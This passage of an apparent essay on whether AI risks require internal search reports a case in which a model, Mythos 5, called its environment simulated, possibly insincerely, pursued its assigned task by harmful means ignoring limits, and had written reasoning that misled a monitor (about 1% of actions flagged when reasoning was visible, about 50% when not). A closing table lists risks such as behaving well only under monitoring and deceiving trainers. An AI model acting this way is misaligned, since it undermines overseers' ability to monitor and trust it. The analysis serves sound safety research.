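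It was unclear whether the model's statements were sincere. The model called its environment simulated in 234 actions. When a tool translated its activations into text, the text for 44 of those actions contained signs that the environment was real. Such tools can invent content, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive. Better knowledge of the network's internals would help answer this question and could also help with monitoring, since the model's written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors. That monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

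The case works better as a counterexample to the first step of the argument. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task, so the misalignment was in what the model was willing to do to complete it. The case isn't evidence that serious harm can happen without search, because Mythos 5 planned at length in text over nearly 1,900 actions.

### Which risks need search

The answer depends on the risk, and in some cases on whether planning in text counts.

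| Risk | Does it need internal search? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A system uses familiar skills for the wrong goal | No | A stored rule can follow a cue that matched the goal only in training |
| A system pursues its assigned task by harmful means | No | It can ignore limits or evidence whether or not it compares plans |
| A system behaves well only when it detects monitoring | No, if training rewarded that pattern | A stored rule can link the cue to the behaviour |
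| A system works out for itself that it should deceive its trainers | It needs planning, but not necessarily within a forward pass | It has to compare what follows from deceiving them with what follows from not doing so |
| A system finds new means to a wrong goal in very unfamiliar situations | Probably, unless it plans in text or an outside program searches for it | Stored responses become less reliable further from training |

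If researchers could show that a network doesn't search within a forward pass, they would have less reason to worry about hidden planning, which matters most for the last two risks. They would still have to test for the first three risks by changing the network's environment and observing its behavior.
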